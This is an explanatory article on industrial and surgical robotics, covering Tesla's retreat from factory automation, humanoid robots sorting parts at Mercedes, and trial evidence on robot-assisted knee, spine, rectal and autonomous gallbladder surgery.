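Tesla had planned to build 5,000 of its Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017 in an unusually automated factory. At the end of March 2018, it was building about 2,000 a week. Elon Musk, the chief executive, said that Tesla had removed a complex network of conveyor belts because it didn't work. A robot meant to lay fibreglass mats on battery packs kept failing to pick up the fluffy material, which people can pick up easily. Tesla later found that the cars didn't need the mats.

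In April 2018 Elon Musk wrote that excessive automation at Tesla had been "my mistake" and that "humans are underrated". An extra assembly line in a tent, which relied more on manual work, helped the company reach 5,000 cars in the last week of June.

This account comes from Tesla itself, and the company had many other problems at the time. Tesla kept using robots to weld and paint its car bodies. It cut back automation mostly in final assembly, where parts bend, hang loose or have to go in at awkward angles. The mats are also an example of a mistake that is easier to avoid, which is automating a step before asking whether the product needs it.

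### Dark factories

A dark factory, also called a lights-out factory, is a plant designed to run with nobody on the floor. Japanese manufacturers pioneered the idea in the 1980s. According to *Human-in-the-Loop* (Lantu and Lestari, 2026), those early plants ran unattended only for certain processes or shifts, and kept many people for setup, maintenance and quality control.

Their review names three modern examples. The strongest is a plant in Japan where the robot maker Fanuc has used robots to build robots in the dark since 2001. Few manufacturers are in Fanuc's position, because it makes a limited range of products to its own designs and employs the people who know best how to fix the machines.

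The other two examples are much further from running without people. Siemens' electronics plant at Amberg in Germany is 75% automated, but more than a thousand people work there. Foxconn, which assembles electronics in China, is said to have replaced 60,000 workers with robots. That number matches a 2016 statement by a local official in Kunshan, who said that one Foxconn factory had cut its workforce from 110,000 to 50,000.

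Lantu and Lestari also report that human participation fell from 85% in 2020 to 40% in 2025. They reviewed 134 publications and didn't survey any factories, so these percentages don't measure how manufacturing has changed.

The term "dark" usually fits part of a plant, such as a row of machine tools that runs overnight cutting metal people loaded in the evening. It is much harder to justify for a whole factory that makes varied products. That may change, and Nieves cites analysts who expect at least one fully automated car assembly plant in China or the United States by 2030. Even there, someone would presumably have to go in when a machine broke down.

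### General-purpose robots on the line

An ordinary factory robot repeats a path that someone programmed for one job. A general-purpose robot is meant to learn many jobs, using a model that produces movements from camera images and an instruction in words. Many are humanoid, on the reasoning that factories are already laid out for human bodies.

Mercedes-Benz has been trying out humanoid robots for more than two years. In March 2024, Axios' *Humanoid robots are joining Mercedes' assembly line* reported that the company was exploring uses for Apollo, a humanoid made by the Texas firm Apptronik, such as bringing parts to assembly workers. About a year into the trials at plants in Hungary and Berlin, Mercedes decided to invest a sum in the low tens of millions in Apptronik, according to heise online's *Humanoid robots*.

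On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind released a new model for such machines. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable yet. The company reported that Apollo 2 robots using the model had sorted parts on Mercedes production lines with 96% success. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), the tests took place at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany, and the project was a proof of concept.

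The robot took loose metal brackets from a bulk bin in the order the line needed them and put each one in its assigned container. One model kept track of the overall job while another moved the arms and hands. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of extra training had improved performance considerably and that little of that performance was lost on the real line, according to 宋 (2026) in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*.

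The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), points out that DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line. It is also unclear whether one attempt meant a single bracket or a complete set. Suppose a set has ten brackets and errors are independent. If the robot places each bracket correctly 96% of the time, only about 66% of sets will be entirely right (0.96^10). If 96% of whole sets were right, the robot placed about 99.6% of individual brackets correctly.

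Results on other tasks suggest that the Mercedes job was a favourable one. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that in DeepMind's own tests, the new model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging cup and set it on a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. Progress is quick, though, since the previous model never succeeded at the toolbox or dustpan tasks and succeeded at the cup task in 29% of attempts.

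DeepMind's humanoid results from July may come from a different model or robot than that comparison. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the Apollo robot's success rates for picking things up as 76.3% from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. With a more dexterous hand, the robot unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time.

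### What the last few per cent cost

A robot that succeeds 96% of the time can still keep a person busy for most of the day. If it makes 600 attempts an hour and a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure, there are 24 failures an hour, which take 48 minutes to fix. At a 99.9% success rate, there is a failure roughly every 100 minutes, and the worker spends about one minute an hour on fixes. The figure of 600 attempts an hour is illustrative, not an estimate of how fast the Mercedes robots worked.

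| Success rate | Failures per hour | Worker's time per hour | Share of time the robot runs if it must wait for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 24 | 48 minutes | 56% |
| 99% | 6 | 12 minutes | 83% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | About 1 minute | 98% |

The figures in the middle columns hold only if the robot can set a failed item aside and carry on. If it has to wait for the worker, it won't reach 600 attempts an hour. At a 96% success rate, it runs for an average of two and a half minutes, or 25 attempts, between failures and then stands still for two minutes. Its availability drops to 56%, not counting any time the worker spends getting to it.

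The table may also explain why a plant might find 99.9% far more useful than 96%. One worker can barely look after one robot at 96%, so the plant saves almost no labour. At 99.9%, the same worker could in principle look after dozens, although some robots would have to wait because failures don't arrive at even intervals.

Two minutes per failure is realistic only if the robot detects that it has failed. A dropped bracket is easy to notice, but one in the wrong container may go unnoticed until someone further down the line tries to fit it to a car. Sorting that out could take much longer than two minutes.

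## Surgical robots guided by the surgeon: accuracy and patient outcomes

Accuracy is a less reliable guide to benefit in surgery than in a factory, which can count the good parts a more accurate robot makes, because a patient can have a well-placed implant and still be in pain. Most surgical robots leave the surgeon in control of every movement, though the form of control varies. Surgeons teleoperate the da Vinci, mainly on soft tissue. When they use the Mako to cut bone for artificial joints, they share control with the robot, pushing the saw by hand while the robot limits where the saw can go.

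### How the da Vinci copies the surgeon's hands

The surgeon sits at a console, watching a magnified 3D picture from a camera inside the patient and holding two jointed controllers. Sensors in the controllers measure the position and angle of each hand many times a second. A computer then scales the movement down. At a setting of 3:1, moving a hand 15 millimetres moves the instrument 5 millimetres. The computer also filters out tremor, which it can do because a hand trembles roughly 8 to 12 times a second and surgeons rarely make deliberate movements that fast. It then calculates how far each joint of the robot must turn, and motors pull the cables that bend the instrument's wrist and close its jaws.

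Each instrument enters the body through a port, a short tube in a small incision, and has to pivot at that point to avoid tearing the tissue around it. The da Vinci's arm is built so that the pivot can't move once staff have lined it up with the port. If the surgeon's hands drift into an awkward position, the surgeon can press a pedal to disconnect the controllers and bring both hands back without moving the instruments.

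Surgical robots can lose accuracy because cables stretch, measurements drift, and every stage between the surgeon's hand and the instrument adds some delay. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) reports that teleoperated robots in clinical use are accurate to about 1 millimetre when calibrated, and that their delay should ideally stay below 150 milliseconds. With a 150-millisecond delay, a hand moving at 50 millimetres a second travels 7.5 millimetres before the instrument starts to follow.

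Surgeons can see most of these errors on the screen and correct them as they operate. The da Vinci makes steady cuts, but it gives less protection against errors of judgement, such as a surgeon mistaking one duct for another and cutting the wrong one.

For most of its history, the da Vinci gave surgeons almost no sense of touch, so they judged how hard they were pulling by watching the tissue stretch. The da Vinci 5, which the FDA cleared in 2024, can use instruments that measure force, and motors in the controllers then push back against the surgeon's hands. This should help most when force is hard to judge by sight, such as when a thread is about to snap. Intuitive, the manufacturer, has reported that surgeons in preclinical tests applied less force to tissue with this feedback, but that result doesn't show whether patients recover better.

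### How the Mako limits a saw

To replace a knee, a surgeon cuts the ends of the thigh bone and shin bone to fit an implant. In a conventional operation, the surgeon saws along metal guides fixed to the bones. Before an operation with the Mako robot, the patient has a CT scan, software turns it into a 3D model of the bones, and the surgeon plans the size, position and angle of the implant.

In the operating theatre, the surgeon pins trackers to both bones so that a camera can follow them. In a step called registration, the surgeon touches a probe to many points on the exposed bone, and the software finds the position of the scanned model that best fits those points. The surgeon also bends the knee to check how tight the ligaments are, and can still adjust the plan. During the cut, the surgeon can move the saw freely inside the planned boundary, but the robot's arm resists when the surgeon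 pushes against the edge.

Older computer systems only showed surgeons where to cut. The Mako robot also prevents cuts outside the plan, according to NIHR's *Robotic Arthroplasty* (2023), a trial protocol from Britain's public funder of health research. This should protect the soft tissue around the bone, which was one reason to hope for less pain after the operation.

Every step can add an error. The patient may move in the scanner, the surgeon may touch too few points for a good fit, someone may knock a tracker after registration, and the saw blade can bend in hard bone. An error in registration is harder to notice than an error on the da Vinci, because the screen can show the saw exactly on the plan even when the plan is misaligned with the real bone. Surgeons therefore check known points again before they cut. Small distances matter, since a cut 1 millimetre too deep at one edge of a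 shin bone 70 millimetres wide tilts the implant by about 0.8 degrees.

The plan itself can also be wrong, and then the arm will hold the saw precisely to a boundary that doesn't suit that knee.

### RACER-Knee

Studies of surgical robots measure technical accuracy (how closely the result matches the plan), complications, and how patients fare afterwards. Accuracy is the easiest to study, because it can be measured on a scan soon after the operation, and a study needs only a modest number of patients to detect a difference. Pain and movement take months to settle, and an implant can last decades before it fails.

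The RACER-Knee trial, published in *The Lancet* in August 2026, measured all three. The University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes* describes it as the largest trial of its kind. The trial enrolled 339 patients with advanced arthritis at 10 British hospitals between December 2021 and December 2023, and randomly assigned them to knee replacement with or without the Mako robot. All 33 surgeons had used the Mako before. Both groups received the same type of implant and followed the same rehabilitation programme, while the surgeons chose the alignment for each knee.

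*RACER-Knee Trial* (Vaishya, 2026) describes how the researchers kept patients and assessors from knowing which operation each patient had. Patients in the conventional group received small incisions where the Mako's pins would have gone. All patients had a CT scan, theatre staff put up extra drapes, and the operation notes concealed the method.

The main outcome was the Forgotten Joint Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when patients are less aware of their artificial joint in daily life.

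| Result | Mako (168 patients) | Conventional (171 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between planned and achieved leg alignment | 2.0° | 2.8° |
| Patients with a serious adverse event | 16 | 16 |
| Average Forgotten Joint Score at 12 months | 49.2 | 50.2 |

The robot was more precise, but the trial found no improvement in patient outcomes. According to HealthDay (2026), the adjusted score was 1.5 points lower with the Mako (95% confidence interval from 7.5 points lower to 4.5 points higher). The researchers designed the trial to detect a 12-point improvement, which this result makes very unlikely, though a benefit of a few points is still possible. Pain, walking and time to discharge were also similar, including in the first days after surgery, when protecting the soft tissue should have helped most.

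The gain in precision was 0.8 degrees on average, about as much as a 1-millimetre error at one edge of the shin bone would cause. That may be too little for most patients to feel. Another explanation, which Vaishya and the trial's leaders raise, is that surgeons don't yet know the ideal position for each knee, in which case a more exact cut wouldn't help much. Vaishya also suggests that the robot's value may lie in preventing the few badly placed implants, which an average can hide.

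Mako operations took 10.5 minutes longer and cost about £950 more, and by the health service's usual limits they were not value for money over the first year. Part of any robot's cost per operation depends on how often the hospital uses it. The protocol, using prices from 2020, gives hire costs of £10,000 to £20,000 a month. At £15,000 a month, a hospital would pay £750 per operation if it did 20 a month and £250 if it did 60.

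Public money funded the trial. Stryker, which makes the Mako, paid for the scans, the robot's disposable parts and 10 minutes of theatre time. The company took no part in analysing or interpreting the results, and the protocol excluded it from the design and reporting. Several of the researchers disclosed ties to device companies. Bias in Stryker's favour is not a major concern, since the result was disappointing for the company.

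A more important limitation is that every patient was scanned. This let the researchers hide the method and test the robotic arm separately from the planning, but it also means the trial can't show whether a scan and a robot together are better than ordinary surgery without a scan, which is the choice most hospitals face.

The researchers will follow the patients for 10 years. In the UK, about 5,000 knee replacements a year need repeat surgery, half of them for problems such as pain, stiffness or early wear that better placement might prevent. One year is too short to see many of these repeat operations. Surgeons already use robots in 6% of knee replacements in the UK, 16% in the US and 42% in Australia.

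### Knee studies that favoured the robot

Other researchers have found better results with knee robots, mostly in studies with weaker designs. Guerreiro, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten joint score one year after robot-assisted total knee arthroplasty*, looked back at 181 patients and found scores of 72.5 with a robot and 61.8 without. RACER-Knee used the same questionnaire, and the gap is close to the 12 points it was designed to detect. But these patients were not randomly assigned to their operations. People who choose or receive a robotic operation may differ from other patients and may expect more from it.

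Patients can have strong expectations of surgical robots. The RACER team learned from researchers running an American trial that recruitment was difficult because patients were asking for the Mako instead of accepting random assignment. *Robotic- and orthosensor-assisted versus manual (ROAM) total knee replacement*, the protocol for another British trial of the Mako, names the lack of masking as the trial's major limitation. Only the robot group had a scan, so patients had to know which group they were in.

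The largest recent result in favour of a robot comes from a German study of 828 knee replacement patients, *Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty demonstrates superior early functional outcomes* (Migliorini, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026). A year after surgery, average pain was 1.2 out of 10 in the robot group and 1.9 in the conventional group. The robot group also reported better function and stability.

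The hospital's booking system assigned each patient to a surgeon, and two surgeons did the robotic operations while two others did the conventional ones. If the first two were slightly better surgeons, the results would overstate the robot's benefit. The robotic pair also fitted the implant to each patient's anatomy and measured ligament balance before cutting, while the other pair judged balance by hand. Migliorini and colleagues doubt that precision alone explains the result and attribute it to the whole workflow. That seems fair and fits with RACER-Knee, where surgeons kept their usual approach to alignment and the robot added little.

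By contrast, *Imageless handheld robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty showed better clinical outcomes* (Bollars, Nathwani and colleagues) reported preliminary one-year randomised results in favour of a handheld robot that needs no scan. *Short-term clinical outcomes of robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty* (Nöth, 2026), a comparison across several hospitals, found that surgeons using a robot had to cut or loosen fewer ligaments and other soft tissues to balance the knee, but patients' overall satisfaction and quality of life were equivalent. RACER-Knee should carry the most weight for the Mako because it was randomised and patients didn't know which method was used, but it can't settle the question for every robot or every way of planning.

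### Soft-tissue surgery

The case for robots is stronger in some cancer operations. *Robotic versus laparoscopic surgery for middle and low rectal cancer (REAL)* (Feng, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) reported on a trial at 11 Chinese hospitals that randomly assigned 1,240 patients with cancer in the middle or lower rectum to robotic or ordinary keyhole surgery. Within 30 days, 16.2% of the robot group had a complication that needed treatment, compared with 23.1% of the other group. Cancer at or very near the edge of the removed tissue was also less common with the robot (4.0% against 7.2%).

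In REAL's later results, published in *JAMA* in 2025, the cancer had returned in or near the pelvis after three years in 1.6% of the robot group and 4.0% of the other group. This is about one recurrence avoided for every 42 patients treated with the robot (1 ÷ 0.024). Overall survival was similar. The surgeons knew which method they were using, which could have affected how they recorded complications but is less likely to explain a difference in recurrence.

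An earlier trial of rectal surgery, ROLARR (Jayne, Pigazzi and colleagues, 2017), had less encouraging results. It compared robotic with ordinary keyhole surgery in 471 patients. Surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 8.1% of robotic operations and 12.2% of ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. ROLARR was smaller than REAL, and its surgeons varied in how much robotic surgery they had done.

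The iROC trial compared robot-assisted with open bladder removal in 338 British patients. Catto, Khetrapal and colleagues reported in 2022 that the robot group spent about two more days alive and out of hospital in the first 90 days. Wound complications affected 5.6% of the robot group and 16.0% of the open-surgery group, and blood clots affected 1.9% and 8.3%. Much of this difference may come from the smaller incisions rather than the robot itself. The REAL trial is the better test of what the robot adds, because both groups had keyhole surgery.

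It makes sense that a robot would help in rectal surgery and make little difference in knee surgery. The pelvis is deep and narrow, which makes straight keyhole instruments awkward to use, and a robot's wristed instruments can reach tissue at angles that straight ones can't. A knee surgeon already has an open view of the bone and guides that work fairly well.

### Screws in the spine

Surgeons hold damaged vertebrae in place by joining them with rods and screws. Each screw passes through a pedicle, a narrow bridge of bone close to the spinal cord and nerves. A screw that breaks through the side of the pedicle can injure a nerve or work loose. Most spine robots hold a guide along the planned path while the surgeon drills and inserts the screw.

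Researchers have published so many reviews of these robots that some papers now summarize those reviews. *Robot-assisted technique versus freehand technique for spine surgery* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers 22 meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of earlier ones. The table shows its findings.

| Outcome | Meta-analyses that favoured the robot |
|---|---|
| Screws entirely inside the pedicle | 12 of 15 |
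| Clinically acceptable screws | 7 of 12 |
| Less damage to the small joints between vertebrae | 9 of 9 |
| Lower radiation dose | 9 of 11 |
| Less repeat surgery | 4 of 6 |
| Fewer complications | 4 of 8 |
| Less pain | 0 of 6 |
| Less disability | 0 of 5 |

In these results, surgical robots show the clearest benefit in the accuracy of screw placement and no benefit in pain or disability. Li and colleagues rated the certainty of most of the evidence as low or very low, with joint damage among the exceptions. There is also less independent evidence than the number of meta-analyses suggests, because many of them pooled the same trials.

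Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Is robot-assisted pedicle screw placement really superior to conventional surgery?*, report less favourable findings for the robot even on accuracy. Of 18 pooled results, seven favoured the robot, nine showed no difference and two favoured freehand placement. All 18 rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Sun and colleagues still write that most results suggest the robot is superior, although only seven of the 18 did.

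In a German cohort, robot-assisted placement of pedicle screws was clearly more accurate than conventional placement, but this made little difference to repeat surgery. Seif, Maragno and colleagues (2025), in *A Retrospective Cohort Study Comparing Robot-Assisted and Conventional Fluoroscopy-Guided Pedicle Screw Placement*, graded each patient by their worst screw. All the screws were entirely inside the bone in 98 of 105 robot patients (93.3%) and 89 of 113 conventional patients (78.8%), a difference of 14.6 percentage points. Surgeons would therefore have to use the robot on about seven patients (1 ÷ 0.146) for one more to have every screw entirely inside the bone.

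However, most imperfectly placed screws cause no trouble. Two patients in the robot group (1.9%) and four in the conventional group (3.5%) needed another operation for a misplaced screw, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if the difference were real, surgeons would have to treat about 61 patients with the robot to prevent one repeat operation.

The study wasn't randomised, and logistics and availability determined which patients got the robot. One of the two people who graded the screws was also one of the two senior surgeons who performed or supervised all the operations. Average blood loss was 156 millilitres with the robot and 564 without, although both groups had minimally invasive surgery. That gap is surprisingly large for a machine that guides screws, so the operations may have differed in other ways.

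A robot can reduce staff exposure to repeated X-rays during surgery, but the patient may receive an extra CT scan beforehand. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-assisted spinal surgery*, point out that studies often fail to separate the two. They have moderate confidence that robots place screws more accurately, low confidence in the evidence on complications and patients' recovery, and very low confidence in the evidence on cost.

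### Learning curves and operating time

A hospital's first results with a robot are often worse than its later ones. In the German cohort, six of the first 40 robot operations had imperfect results (15%, not far below the 21% in the conventional group), compared with only one of the next 65. Another study that Seif and colleagues cite found that experienced surgeons reached a steady level of accuracy after 25 operations and junior surgeons after about 40. Li, Yan and colleagues put the number at around 50.

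A surgeon who does two robotic spine operations a month would need nearly two years to do 40. The results of a trial that includes such surgeons will partly reflect their inexperience, while a trial limited to experts will show what the robot can do when used skillfully. RACER-Knee required surgeons to have experience with the Mako, so inexperience is unlikely to explain its result.

Robots usually make operations longer, at least at first. Staff have to drape the robot, calibrate it and register the patient, and sometimes registration fails and the surgeon finishes without the robot. Ten of the 16 meta-analyses of operating time in the 2025 umbrella review found that robotic spine surgery took longer, although the German cohort found no significant difference. Studies also start timing at different points. A surgeon may place each screw faster while the whole operation takes more theatre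 time, which the hospital has to pay for.

### Physical strain on surgeons

Ordinary keyhole surgery is physically hard on surgeons, who stand for hours, often with their arms raised and their necks turned towards a screen. The long instruments pivot at the skin, so their tips move in the opposite direction to the surgeon's hands. At the da Vinci robot's console, the surgeon sits with both forearms supported, and the instruments move the same way as the hands.

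Liang and colleagues asked five senior surgeons to rate how demanding it was to move pegs across a training board with three systems. On average, the surgeons rated the physical demand at 1.6 with the da Vinci robot and 8.2 with hand-held instruments. They rated the mental demand at 2.0 with the da Vinci and 8.8 with hand-held instruments. Their average ratings for the third system, an experimental humanoid robot, were in between on both measures.

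This comparison probably exaggerates the da Vinci's advantage. The hand-held instruments had bendable wrists, which take practice, and participants had only about five minutes to get used to them. All 13 surgeons who did the exercise averaged 878 seconds by hand, although the usual limit is 300, and 118 seconds with the da Vinci. A short exercise also can't show whether surgeons who use a console for 20 years have fewer neck and back problems, since leaning into a viewer all day also causes strain. If robots do reduce strain, hospitals could have a reason to buy them even where patients do no better, but they should then count the reduced strain as a benefit to staff.

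### Humanoid robots in pig operations

In July 2026, news outlets reported that humanoid robots had removed the gallbladders of two live pigs at the University of California San Diego. Surgeons controlled the robots remotely, as *US scientists use Chinese humanoid robot to carry out keyhole surgery* (Shi, 2026) mentions just below its headline. Headlines such as ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) could leave the impression that no surgeon was involved.

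In the study by Liang and colleagues, surgeons made the incisions and placed the ports. One senior surgeon then controlled the robot's instruments from a console in both operations, while another surgeon helped at the bedside. The team had no clip applier that the robot could use, so a person closed off the duct and artery with ordinary keyhole instruments. ABC News, citing the university, reported that two humanoid robots completed the second operation. But according to the study, a second robot held the camera and tissue only briefly, during the first operation, and human assistants did most of that work in both.

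The division of control was therefore the same as with a da Vinci, but the machine was much less suited to the job. The humanoid had no mechanically fixed pivot at the incision, so it had to calculate the pivot's position from markers its head camera had detected before the operation. The pivot moved as the pig breathed and the robot's base drifted. If the drift became too large, the team stopped to recalibrate. They recalibrated or repositioned the robot eight times in the first operation and four in the second.

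The delay between the surgeon's hand and the instrument was about 156 milliseconds, just above the desirable limit. In bench tests, the instrument stayed within about 1.3 millimetres of a straight line, but when it traced a circle 80 millimetres across, the circle's radius was off by about 10 millimetres. Liang and colleagues blame this mainly on the instruments, which were made for human hands. The manufacturer doesn't publish their exact dimensions, so the team measured them by hand.

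The surgeon completed both operations without switching to another method, and spent 56 minutes actively controlling the robot in the first and 32 in the second. The second pig had minor bleeding from the liver and a small bile leak, which the team managed. Two operations by one surgeon are far too few to estimate a complication rate.

A humanoid robot could be cheaper than a purpose-built surgical robot, take up less room and use instruments that hospitals already have. One of the surgeons, Shanglei Liu, imagines using it on a ship or in a village. It would still need skilled people beside the patient to place the ports, exchange instruments and take over if the connection failed. Four members of the surgical team rated its overall readiness for clinical use at an average of 2.5 out of 5. They reported overheating and limited strength and reach. The robot operated with gloves over its arms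 because its parts can't go through a hospital steriliser.

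## Surgical machines that carry out steps by themselves

A surgeon controlled the humanoid robots in the San Diego pig operations, but some other machines cut or irradiate tissue without a person guiding the tool. Those in routine use follow a plan that a clinician approved beforehand. Researchers are also testing robots that use camera images to work out their movements during the operation. Most of these tests are on models, removed organs and animals.

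### Machines that already treat patients

The TSolution One mills bone for hip and knee implants. As with the Mako, the surgeon plans the implant on a CT scan beforehand and matches the exposed bone to that scan in theatre. The surgeon also fixes the leg to the robot, which then moves a spinning cutter along the planned path. It senses bone movement and the force on the cutter, and pauses if either exceeds a limit. It doesn't recognise ligaments or muscle, so the surgeon has to hold them out of the way. The surgeon can stop the cutter with a handheld control but can't steer it. If the bone has slipped, the surgeon must match it to the scan again before the robot continues.

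The AquaBeam treats an enlarged prostate, which can block the flow of urine. The surgeon passes its handpiece up the urethra, locks it in place, and marks on ultrasound images which tissue to remove and which to spare. The machine then sweeps a high-pressure jet of salt water through the tissue marked for removal, usually for a few minutes, adjusting the jet's angle and strength to reach the planned depth. The surgeon follows progress on live ultrasound and can stop the jet by lifting a foot from a pedal. The jet doesn't seal blood vessels, so the surgeon has to control the bleeding afterwards. Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, date autonomous surgery to 1991, when a robot called PROBOT first removed prostate tissue.

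In laser eye surgery, the surgeon approves a correction based on measurements of the eye. A suction ring holds the eye still while one laser cuts a thin flap in the cornea, the eye's clear front surface. The surgeon lifts the flap, and a second laser reshapes the tissue underneath with brief pulses. A camera tracks the pupil hundreds of times a second, and the machine moves the beam to follow it or pauses if the eye moves too far. The surgeon can stop either laser with a pedal. The second laser can usually resume where it left off, but if the suction fails partway through the flap, the surgeon may have to postpone the operation.

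Robotic radiosurgery destroys a tumour with radiation, without an incision. With the CyberKnife, one such machine, a doctor outlines the tumour and the organs to protect on a scan, and a physicist checks the calculated dose. A robot arm then moves the radiation source around the patient to deliver beams from many angles. X-ray images taken during the treatment show whether the patient has shifted, and the arm corrects for small movements. Staff watch from outside the room and can pause the beam. They can't see the radiation's effect on the tumour, which may take months to shrink, so most of the checking has to happen before treatment starts.

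Gumbs and colleagues point out that the autonomy of bone mills, eye lasers and radiosurgery machines is programmed rather than learned. A clinician can therefore inspect the whole plan before treatment starts. After that, the clinician's main decision is whether to let the machine continue.

### Why soft tissue is harder

A fixed plan works as long as the target keeps its shape and the machine can locate it, as with a clamped thigh bone. Machines can also handle regular movement. A radiosurgery robot can follow a lung tumour by tracking the rise and fall of the chest, because each breath is much like the last. Soft tissue is harder because operating on it changes its shape. The surgeon has to pull on it to see underneath, each cut lets it sag or spring open, and blood can hide the landmarks. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* predicts that autonomy will be slow to reach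 the chest, where the lungs keep moving and the great vessels are close by.

When removing a kidney tumour, for example, the surgeon tries to take a thin margin of healthy tissue with it. Too thin a margin may leave cancer behind, and too wide a margin removes more healthy kidney than necessary. To cut beneath the tumour, the surgeon has to pull it aside, and the margin may then hide the tumour from view. By then, the kidney no longer matches the scan taken before the operation. A cut into the tumour may go unnoticed until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later.

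Kilmer and colleagues built a robot that updates its plan as it cuts. A depth camera measures the visible surface of the kidney, and a neural network trained on simulated cuts uses this to estimate the shape of the whole organ, including the hidden tumour. The robot then proposes an updated plan. After a person has checked it, one arm cuts with electric current while another holds the tissue with a suction gripper. In eight operations on gel models of patients' kidneys, the robot made 77 cuts and left no tumour at the edge. It aimed for a margin of 6 millimetres and was off by 1.6 millimetres on average.

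Kilmer and colleagues cite a figure that surgeons doing this operation on patients leave tumour at the edge about 5.5% of the time. A robot with the same failure rate would have a 64% chance of eight clean results in a row (0.945^8), so the experiment can't show that the robot is better than a surgeon. The gel models also lay still on a bench, but a living kidney moves with every breath.

### Stitching bowel with STAR

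The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) has joined two cut ends of bowel in living animals. Bowel is soft and shifts when the thread is pulled. An early version of the robot did this in pigs through an open incision. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version that worked through keyhole incisions. The robot's camera tracked fluorescent markers on the bowel and measured its surface in three dimensions. Software proposed several stitching plans, the operator chose one, and the robot placed the stitches. In bench tests, STAR was more consistent than expert surgeons who stitched by hand or with a da Vinci robot.

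Operating on living animals was more difficult. STAR operated on four pigs and placed 66% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. At that rate, about seven stitches in a join of 20 would need another attempt. A single gap can let the bowel leak and cause a serious infection, so someone has to notice which stitches need redoing.

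STAR relied on a special camera, markers and a sequence of steps that engineers had written by hand. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a newsletter article, contrasts STAR with a newer system that learned from ordinary colour video.

### How SRT-H turns words into movement

That newer system is the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, or SRT-H. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it to do part of a gallbladder removal on a research version of the da Vinci. In this part of the operation, the surgeon clips shut and cuts the duct that carries bile from the gallbladder and the artery that supplies it with blood.

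SRT-H consists of two policies, which in robotics are programs that turn what a robot senses into its next action. Every three seconds, the high-level policy uses the five latest images from the main camera to produce an instruction for the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also produces a flag that shows whether something needs correcting and a corrective instruction, such as moving the right gripper away from the camera.

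The low-level policy receives the instruction for the next step, or the corrective instruction if the flag is on. It uses this instruction and images from the main camera and small cameras on the instruments to generate about two seconds of movement. In a video on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier moves towards both tubes at once. The high-level policy then issues a correction, and the applier clips only one.

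*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy chose the right next step 97% of the time and set the flag correctly 95% of the time, but chose the right correction from 18 possible movements only 70% of the time. A wrong correction may do little harm if a better one follows three seconds later, but it matters much more if the scissors are already closing. According to The Robot Report, people can also correct the robot by speaking to it, for example by telling it to move its left arm slightly.

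### What the robot learned from

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which consist of more than 18,000 recordings, about 20 hours in total, from 34 pig gallbladders outside the body. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, made the recordings by teleoperating the robot. The work is divided into 17 steps. The robot first grasps the gallbladder. For each tube, it then places three clips and makes one cut, returning to its starting position after each of these four actions.

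To record each step many times on the same organ, the assistants used clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors before they closed. They clipped and cut properly only in the last repetition. They also recorded themselves deliberately putting an instrument in the wrong place and then correcting it. These corrections taught the low-level policy what to do when the flag was on.

People had already done some of the hardest work by dissecting the tissue around the two tubes until both were clearly visible. A third robot arm held the gallbladder still throughout. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. Surgeons can't exclude patients with anatomy like this, even though they can easily clip the wrong tube.

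Kim and colleagues tested the design by removing one part at a time, a method called ablation. One version had no corrective instructions, and another had no cameras on the instruments. A third skipped the training stage in which the high-level policy learned from corrections people made while the robot was running. The last replaced the two policies with a single one. The team compared success, speed and recovery from mistakes, and concluded that the two-level design helped the robot recover.

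Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) report results for the version without instrument cameras in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*. It placed the first clip in three of three attempts, placed the third clip in two of three, and cut the duct in two of three. These seven successes in nine attempts suggest that the extra cameras may help, but there were too few attempts to be sure. The cameras could be a problem in a living body. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) left SRT-H's predecessor out of a gallbladder dissection test because water or blood can damage the cameras.

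### What eight successes out of eight show

SRT-H completed all 17 steps on eight gallbladders that weren't in its training data. Nobody corrected it, although it paused for people to load clips and change instruments. In a preliminary comparison, it moved its instruments a shorter distance and more smoothly than an expert surgeon did, but took about 41% longer.

The ability to recover from failures matters a lot in a long procedure, because even a small chance of failure at each step adds up. If a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time and can't recover from a failure, it will complete all 17 steps in only 84% of operations (0.99^17). To reach 95%, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.7% of the time.

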